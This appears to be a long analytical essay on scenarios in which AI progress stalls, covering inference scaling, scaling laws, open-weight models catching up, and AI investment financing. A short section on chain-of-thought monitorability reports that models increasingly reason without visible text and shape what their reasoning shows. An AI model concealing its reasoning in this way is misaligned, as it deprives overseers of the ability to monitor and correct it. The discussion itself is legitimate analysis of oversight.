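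Newer results are broadly similar. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of inference, while those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but both ratios fall within the 2023 range.

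Token counts probably overstate the extra compute used by the smaller models, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. If both groups of models had followed the Chinchilla rule, the smaller ones would have had about a third as many parameters, and 14 times as many tokens would have taken only about 4.5 times as much compute. But the comparison averages over different companies' models, which differ in much more than training compute.

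The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day in 2025, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as much per additional token as the smaller model's, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. In general, the larger model made better use of extra reasoning on the harder tests, so inference is a weaker substitute for training at the frontier, where developers would most want a substitute.

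In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. That number has tended to rise, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But at the usual fivefold growth a year, training compute grows tenfold in only about 17 months. By the 2023 estimate, making up for three years without growth in training compute would take between 125 and 16,000 times as much inference compute on every task. Even 125 times is close to the most that these methods can usefully employ.

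### Ord's case that the cost keeps coming back

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent progress came from spending more compute when the model is used. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from the effect of the longer reasoning that RL makes possible. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on.

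1. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic scale, and got a nearly straight line.
2. He found the point on that line where the reasoning model used as many tokens as the earlier model. The gap between their scores there is the gain from RL alone.
3. The rest of the climb, up to the reasoning model's best score, is the gain from longer reasoning.

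| Test | Gain from RL alone | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition maths (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock maths olympiad qualifier (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long. Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had attributed about half of the gain to each source using the same data. Ord's method is more careful because it accounts for the reasoning model writing longer answers even with its reasoning mode off, but his analysis covers only one pair of models. The division is also somewhat artificial, since the earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the RL.

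His argument about cost doesn't depend on the exact split. A developer pays for training once, so a $500 million training run adds 5 cents to the cost of each task if the model handles 10 billion tasks, and half a cent if it handles 100 billion. But if longer reasoning raises the inference cost of a task from 1 cent to 30 cents, the developer pays the extra 29 cents on every task, however many customers it has.

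Price data support part of this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best models on standard tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. At a fixed cost, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. On tests of competition maths and software engineering, higher spending explained much less of the improvement.

### Falling prices, and models that learn from their own reasoning

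The main reply to Ord, from the same study, is that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed about threefold, and cheaper hardware and competition contributed the rest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the cost. At the fastest rate, 10-fold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

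Some of the rising cost also comes from models doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for measuring inference cost as a share of what a person would charge. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $3 when a person would charge $60. If a better model does a ten-hour task for $30 when a person would charge $600, the cost is ten times as high but the share is still 5%, so AI labour is no less competitive. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind. Getting an existing model to do longer tasks than it can normally do is much more expensive. In fields where answers are easy to check, the post suggests, doubling the length of task a model can complete might take eight times as much compute. At that rate, going from a one-day task to an eight-day task would take 512 times as much.

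A developer can also do the extra computation once, during training, instead of every time the model is used, by training the model on the results of its own long reasoning. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It played 25,000 games using search, then trained its network to choose the moves that search had found without having to search. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated for 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Within 36 hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the world champion Lee Sedol.

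With language models, the developer has the model reason at length about many problems, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the next model to produce them more directly. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used o1 in this way to make training data for o3. Go is an ideal case for this method because the rules determine who won. Epoch AI cautions that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in real use.

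The reply rebuts the claim that high costs last, but it is weaker against the claim that they matter in a stall. Prices for existing AI abilities fall because developers keep training better models and buying better chips. If developers stopped doing either, prices would fall more slowly, and the most capable uses of AI would stay expensive for longer.

### When extra inference can replace a larger model

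More reasoning can't supply information that a model never took in. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One likely reason is that a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully from the misreading.

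Two other tests with images fit this pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which asks questions about scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% against 59%). *TuringSpace* (2026) gave ten models interactive visual puzzles, and the models that reasoned most tended to succeed least. Turning up the effort still helped some of the models, so this doesn't mean reasoning did harm. The better models reasoned longer mainly on the hard puzzles, while the weaker ones reasoned nearly as much on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

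Extra compute at inference works best on long problems whose individual steps the model can already do, and whose answers it or a program can check. Mathematics and programming fit this description well, and there it can substitute for about ten times as much training compute, sometimes more. It is a poor substitute when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't perceive its input accurately, or when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

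### Whoever can pay for a single answer

When a model's performance depends on how much compute it uses to answer, people with the same model no longer have the same capability. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to get o3's best results on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that rich and poor could no longer use the same AI after OpenAI introduced a tier that cost ten times as much.

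Spending more compute on each answer changes which kinds of misuse are affordable. Suppose an ordinary answer costs 10 cents and a better one costs 10,000 times as much, or $1,000. A company with a billion tasks would have to pay $1 trillion, while a criminal group that needs ten hard answers, perhaps about a weapon or a way into a bank's network, would pay $10,000. Ord points out that stolen or freely downloadable models are less valuable to a business if running them is the main expense. But they could become more dangerous when used by someone who has only a few questions.

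Costly inference makes other dangers less immediate. The chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it (millions, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei). If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human experts might then cost more than the experts, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them before they spread through the economy. Prices are falling 5- to 10-fold a year, which would offset the hundredfold increase in two to three years. If hardware stopped getting cheaper and only the threefold annual gain from algorithms continued, that would take about four years.

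### Rules that count only training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10²⁶. An international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴. None of these thresholds includes the compute used to run a model. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

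Ruiloba Portilla, who did the study as part of a fellowship at the institute, thinks such a large jump is unlikely because scores level off before then, and the measured exchange rates support him. A jump of about tenfold is much more plausible. It could make a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, perform like one well above it.

Regulators could lower the training-compute threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Developers are already expected to take inference into account under the code of practice that accompanies the European law. Thresholds remain useful in the meantime, since the models with the most training compute also gain from extra inference and are still likely to be the most capable. However, watching the largest data centres will reveal less than it used to, because inference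 can run at many smaller sites.

### Reasoning that people can read

Long written reasoning helps oversight because people and monitoring software can read it. A model that plans a cyberattack over thousands of words leaves far more evidence than one that produces the attack directly. The record may be incomplete or misleading, but it can reveal problems that don't appear in the final answer.

Models also do some reasoning without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

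A stall in pretraining could therefore help overseers. If developers could no longer improve what a model does without writing out its reasoning, and had to rely on longer written reasoning, overseers could see more of its work. But high inference costs give developers a reason to train models to reach the same answers in fewer words, which would leave less of the reasoning visible.

### Which stalls leave this route open

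A data wall leaves this way of scaling mostly open, since a model can reason for longer without any new human text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects to make many attempts at each problem should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because each attempt then takes less compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to that rule. But a developer short of text may have to do the opposite and build larger models, which take more compute to run.

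A shortage of power at individual sites does little harm either, because separate answers can be computed at different sites. If investors pulled out, the existing chips would still work, and developers could keep offering long reasoning to customers willing to cover the running costs.

A general shortage of chips or electricity is much more serious. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. However, according to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much work. If the stock of chips stopped growing and that improvement somehow continued, a developer could give every task ten times as much inference after about four years. It could do so immediately only by taking on a tenth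 as many tasks.

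## When each gain costs more than the last

Even a developer with all the chips, electricity and text it wants can find that each new model is a smaller improvement on the last. This kind of stall is hard to spot because returns to compute have diminished for as long as anyone has measured them.

### A law with falling returns built in

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the Chinchilla scaling law to more than 400 training runs:

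**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

The error L is the sum of a fixed floor, E, a term that shrinks with more parameters (N), and a term that shrinks with more training tokens (D). L measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among e^L equally likely tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With 20 tokens per parameter, they give these errors:

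| Training compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | Total error | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²² | 0.243 | 2.060 | 7.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.107 | 1.924 | 6.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 0.047 | 1.864 | 6.5 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 0.021 | 1.838 | 6.3 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.817 | 6.2 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56% of the error above the floor, so the gains shrink from 0.136 to 0.060 to 0.026. The last rows are extrapolations. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, while the optimal size under the law for Grok 4's compute is 2 trillion.

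An older law looks even less favourable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, with no floor. Under this law, ten times the compute lowers the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of compute could halve the total error of a model like the one in the Grok 4 row, because the floor is too high. Compute can reduce only the error above the floor, which falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants, this exponent is about 0.18, so halving the error above the floor takes 49 times as much compute. With the original constants, it takes about 90 times as much.

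Diminishing returns are therefore normal. Progress has looked steady because developers have multiplied their compute every year. At fivefold growth, a developer removes about 25% of the remaining error above the floor each year. If spending froze and compute grew only 1.4-fold, the yearly reduction would drop to 6%, even though the scaling law had not changed. A real fall in returns would mean the exponent shrank or error levelled off above the floor the formula predicts.

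### Why a small gain in accuracy can matter

A small fall in error can still make a model much more useful. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the longest task it can complete half the time:

**number of steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p**

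At 99% accuracy the model can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. The gain on a test of single steps would be less than one percentage point, but the model could do tasks ten times as long. The effect is strong only near 100% accuracy. Going from 50% to 60% raises the number of steps from 1 to about 1.4.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of many five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Without written reasoning, even the best of this group, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear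 to shrink as models grew, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained by RL to reason before answering did not.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions leading reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally hard, GPT-5's result would require 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's 99.95%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points would therefore let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

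Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where there may be several correct plans and some steps are harder than others. The researchers think success on their task is necessary, but not sufficient, for success on long real tasks. Their measure also gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake.

Extra compute may help more on real tasks than this arithmetic implies. If mistakes per step fell only as fast as the error above the floor, doubling the length of task a model can complete would take 49 to 90 times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, which implies that less than five times as much is enough. One possible reason is that more capable models recover from mistakes that the formula treats as fatal.

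### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people took its modest gains as proof that scaling had stalled.

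Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the first reports by saying there was no wall. The best evidence for his view was the new reasoning models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later measured about 10% for the released version of o3, which was still a large improvement.

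Ho and colleagues later placed the main models on a single scale of capability.

| Model | Released | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1, high effort | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5 was 0.49 above GPT-4, which was released almost two years earlier, while the best models overall were gaining 0.55 a year. It was also less capable than o1, which was already on sale. So the sceptics were right that a larger pretraining run no longer kept a developer at the frontier.

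But GPT-4.5 still gained slightly more than its extra compute alone should have added. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, and Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold increase should add about 0.39. The missing part was the gain from better algorithms, which should have added more than 0.5 over the same period. Much of that progress had moved into training models to reason, which GPT-4.5 didn't get.

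People again said AI had hit a wall when GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, although it was 0.56 above GPT-4.5 after less than six months. Later results were strong evidence against a general stall. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had provided new ways to turn compute into capability.

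### How to recognise a real fall in returns

A single test can't show whether returns have fallen. Ho and colleagues model each score as an S-shaped function of capability, so even steady progress produces uneven gains. As capability rises in equal steps, a score might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The shrinking gains at the end look like a slowdown, but capability is still rising at the same rate. Tier 4 of FrontierMath can barely measure further progress, since a model that scores 97.6% has almost no room to raise its score.

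Ho and colleagues combine many tests into one scale, which helps as long as some of the tests remain hard for the best models. The scale is still less reliable at the top. They think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them.

Secrecy about compute is a bigger obstacle. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fivefold yearly growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year to capability and better algorithms add 0.30, which together nearly match the observed trend. Suppose the total fell to 0.41. Developers might be increasing their compute only twofold a year, with the same return as before, or still fivefold, with each increase adding less than half as much as it used to. An outsider who doesn't know how much compute went into the models can't tell which.

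The developer can find out directly by training a series of models with the same method, fitting a scaling law to the smaller ones and comparing the largest with the prediction. Marin Community (2026), an open research project, does this in public and reports laws that hold at 300 times the compute of the runs used to fit them. Its smaller models also show why ordinary test scores can mislead. Models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP did little better than chance on hard tests, even though the probability they gave to correct answers rose smoothly with compute.

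A single disappointing run would prove little, because the formula used to predict its result may be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla law predicts less accurately the further it goes beyond the runs used to fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slopes can differ between ranges or training methods. The evidence would be stronger if several developers, using different data and methods, all fell further short of their predictions as their models grew. Outsiders would probably learn of this late, perhaps when companies stopped commissioning larger runs.

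### When followers catch up

If extra compute buys little, a company with a huge budget has trouble staying ahead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that increases its spending every year with a follower whose budget stays constant. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and shared algorithms, so the follower's effective compute also grows, only more slowly. The gap between their errors is:

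**gap = A × (1/C_follower^α − 1/C_leader^α)**

Here C is effective compute, and A and α are constants for the whole curve. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues assume, 11.25-fold a year for the leader and 4.5-fold for the follower, the leader has 16 times the follower's effective compute after three years and 3,800 times after nine. If halving the error takes 90 times the compute, the gap after three years is 17% of the error both started with, and after nine years it is 9%.

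The result depends on what people value. If a single mistake ruins a task, the length of task a model can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error. After those nine years, the leader could handle tasks about 3.6 times as long as the follower could, and its lead would still be growing. Fogelson and colleagues prove that followers always converge with the leader on any measure that has a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure with no maximum, they converge only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

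Chess illustrates both cases. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer no longer gives much advantage against humans, though it still helps against another chess program.

Some dangerous skills have a threshold beyond which further improvement matters less. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a step in making a weapon, for example, a better model may add little to that particular harm. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many developers could eventually reach such a threshold, and that chip restrictions would only delay them. In other cases, such as attacking a network whose defenders also use AI, having the stronger model may always be an advantage.

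Their theorems describe the long run, and the leader can pull further ahead for years before followers start to catch up. Catching up also takes longer if leaders keep their best algorithms secret. But leaders might stop increasing their spending if they saw poor returns. Their compute advantage would then stop growing, and followers would catch up sooner.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a good test because anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score to the day its own weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175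 days behind in December.

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the larger figure may be closer to the true gap in everyday use. These comparisons also can't include the stronger models that companies haven't released.

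The best closed models keep their lead by continuing to improve. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on one index and the best closed model 58. By early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The delays measured so far suggest that open models would catch up within a year if the best closed models stopped improving.

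Part of their speed comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Shanghai team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A follower can reuse each answer after paying for it once, which saves compute. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

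Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need advanced chips to use it. The Shanghai team itself warned that relying on distillation too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the leaders stalled, distillation would help followers catch up but would do little to help them go further.

### A lower peak or a wider spread?

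Falling returns would leave the most capable systems weaker than they would otherwise have been. That would reduce any danger that only much stronger systems could pose, such as inventing a new kind of weapon or escaping the control of a well-prepared developer. It would not reduce the dangers that existing models pose. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

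For such dangers, the number of people with access matters a lot. If each group with a capable model had a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, five groups would have about a 5% chance of causing at least one that year, and a hundred groups about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show how wider access could cancel out the benefit of lower peak capability.

However, most of that wider access would come even without a stall, because followers reach today's level of capability through cheaper chips, shared algorithms and distillation. A stall at the frontier might even delay them slightly, since they would have no stronger models to learn from. But it would also take away the leaders' head start. When a new model can find software flaws that older ones miss, its developer can give defenders access some months before an equally capable model is free to download. Without better models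 at the frontier, defenders and attackers would soon be using the same tools.

Whether that is worse depends on how well defence works. Fogelson and colleagues point out that having many near-frontier systems is alarming if a single misaligned one is enough for a catastrophe, but may be protective if well-behaved systems can jointly contain the bad ones. Software repairs are slow, so losing a head start is harmful there. For dangers that no existing model can yet pose, the lower peak in capability matters more, because a capability can't be copied until some model has it.

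## A collapse in AI investment

Investors might stop paying for larger models if each new model brought a smaller improvement than the last. They could also pull out while AI was still improving quickly, because interest rates rose or because debts came due before the revenue arrived. In both cases the existing chips would keep working, so developers' compute would stop growing rather than shrink.

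### Who pays for the build-out

Most AI investment comes from four companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, though not all of it on AI, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

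They have paid for most of this from the profits of their other businesses, but have little cash left over. Their combined free cash flow, which is what remains after running costs and investment, was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70% from the year before. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in.

Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Smaller firms called neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, rely more on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. One of them, CoreWeave, has taken on more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS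 spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

Developers also sell shares. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its stock market listing in November and a private sale, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). The main buyers included Google, Nvidia and TSMC (Dina's *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). All three earn more when AI developers buy more compute.

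Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on that company's chips. The chip company's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer then fails, the chip company loses both its investment and a customer.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The financing is opaque partly because companies set up to own data centres borrow against a technology company's promise to lease the building or guarantee the debt. The Bank puts the largest cloud companies' total exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential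 Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

### Bubble or real demand?

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the spending requires. Google put 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last longer. Suppose the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 divides the same way and the buildings last 20 years. To recover the purchase price, they need:

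**(730 × 0.65 ÷ 6) + (730 × 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ $92 billion a year**

This comes on top of electricity, staff and interest. A trillion dollars of investment in 2027 would add another $126 billion a year. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world can earn around $100 billion a year. A few such companies could support this year's investment, but several more years of investment growth would require AI to take over a noticeable part of the world's paid work.

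Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that customers will pay for AI. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion and later reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The company nearly covered its operating expenses in those six months, after an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

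Cloud companies are seeing the same demand. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow more than 40% in each of the next two years. Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing capacity than its suppliers would sell, whereas capacity sits idle after a speculative boom.

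Anthropic is vulnerable because its obligations last longer than its customers' commitments. Usage-based sales make up 80% of its revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. Its $518 billion compute bill equals about 11 years of revenue at the rate of that $11.5 billion quarter. One equipment lease costs $125 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year, which is more than half of annual revenue at the same rate. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has already ordered.

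Strong demand makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company can fail while customers are still waiting to buy. CoreWeave says its $104 billion of orders can cover its debts, but it will receive part of that money only if it has the capacity and can deliver the service (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points*, 2026).

### How a crash would unfold

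Parts of this sequence have already happened.

1. **Bad news lowers expected profits.** On 5 November, after the Democrats' large victory in the American midterm elections, investors feared new limits on building data centres. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the day's loss on the Nasdaq 100 index as 6.4%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028.
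2. **Lenders charge more or refuse.** That day the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 12.7% of the insured sum per year. If creditors recovered 40% of their money in a default, that price would imply roughly a 21% chance of default each year (12.7 ÷ 0.6). The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.
3. **Companies that can't borrow cancel orders.** Chip makers and builders lose sales. Their share prices fall, and those that invested in their own customers lose that money too.
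4. **Indebted data-centre firms fail.** Suppose a neocloud borrows the full $10 billion price of its chips and repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years it owes $6 billion. If rents have fallen 57% and resale prices have fallen with them, the chips are worth only $4.3 billion, so nobody will refinance the loan.
5. **The largest companies survive but spend less.** Advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services still bring in money. Shareholders who tolerated negative cash flow during the boom now want it to end.
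6. **Developers cut training and research.** Suppose half of a developer's compute budget serves customers and half goes to research and training. If it cuts the total by a quarter and protects its customers, research and training lose half of their budget.

The 57% in the fourth step is the actual fall in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 between late 2023 and October 2025 (Feeley 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). Rents rose again in 2026 because chips were scarce, which helped such borrowers. A crash that reduced demand for AI would remove that benefit.

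By early December the sequence had gone little further than the second step. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres, and CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). But investors had mostly become more selective rather than abandoning the industry, and the strongest companies could still raise money. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, and after the November sell-off it sold 1.127 billion at $83.

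Contracts would slow a crash, since companies that have promised to buy equipment can't easily back out. They would also spread the losses, because each cancelled or renegotiated contract would reduce income that another company expected and may have borrowed against.

### Why the machines would keep running

A one-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion to build, according to another comment on *Slowdown After 2028*: roughly $34 billion for computing equipment and $16 billion for everything else. If it runs at full power all year on electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour, its power bill is:

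**1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.5 billion a year**

Suppose staff and repairs cost as much again, so the site costs $1 billion a year to run. If the equipment lasts six years and the buildings last 20, the original owner needs about $7.5 billion a year to cover running costs and recover the purchase price, before paying any interest. If rents fall by two-thirds, the site earns $2.5 billion and the owner can't repay its loans. But a new owner who buys the site out of bankruptcy for $5 billion makes $1.5 billion a year after running costs and recovers the purchase price in a little over three years. An owner has no financial reason to switch the chips off until rents fall by more than 85%.

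Few chips would wear out soon after a crash either. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old and only about 3% is more than three years old. If chips last six years, nearly all of this compute would still be working three years after a crash. Some chips would fail earlier, and owners might stop maintaining the least efficient ones.

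Even a severe cut in spending would leave the total growing for a while. If the newest year's chips make up 70% of the stock and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the next year would look like this:

| Spending on new chips | Growth in the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the old trend | 3.3× |
| Stays flat | 2.0× |
| Falls by half | 1.5× |
| Falls by 80% | 1.2× |
| Stops | none |

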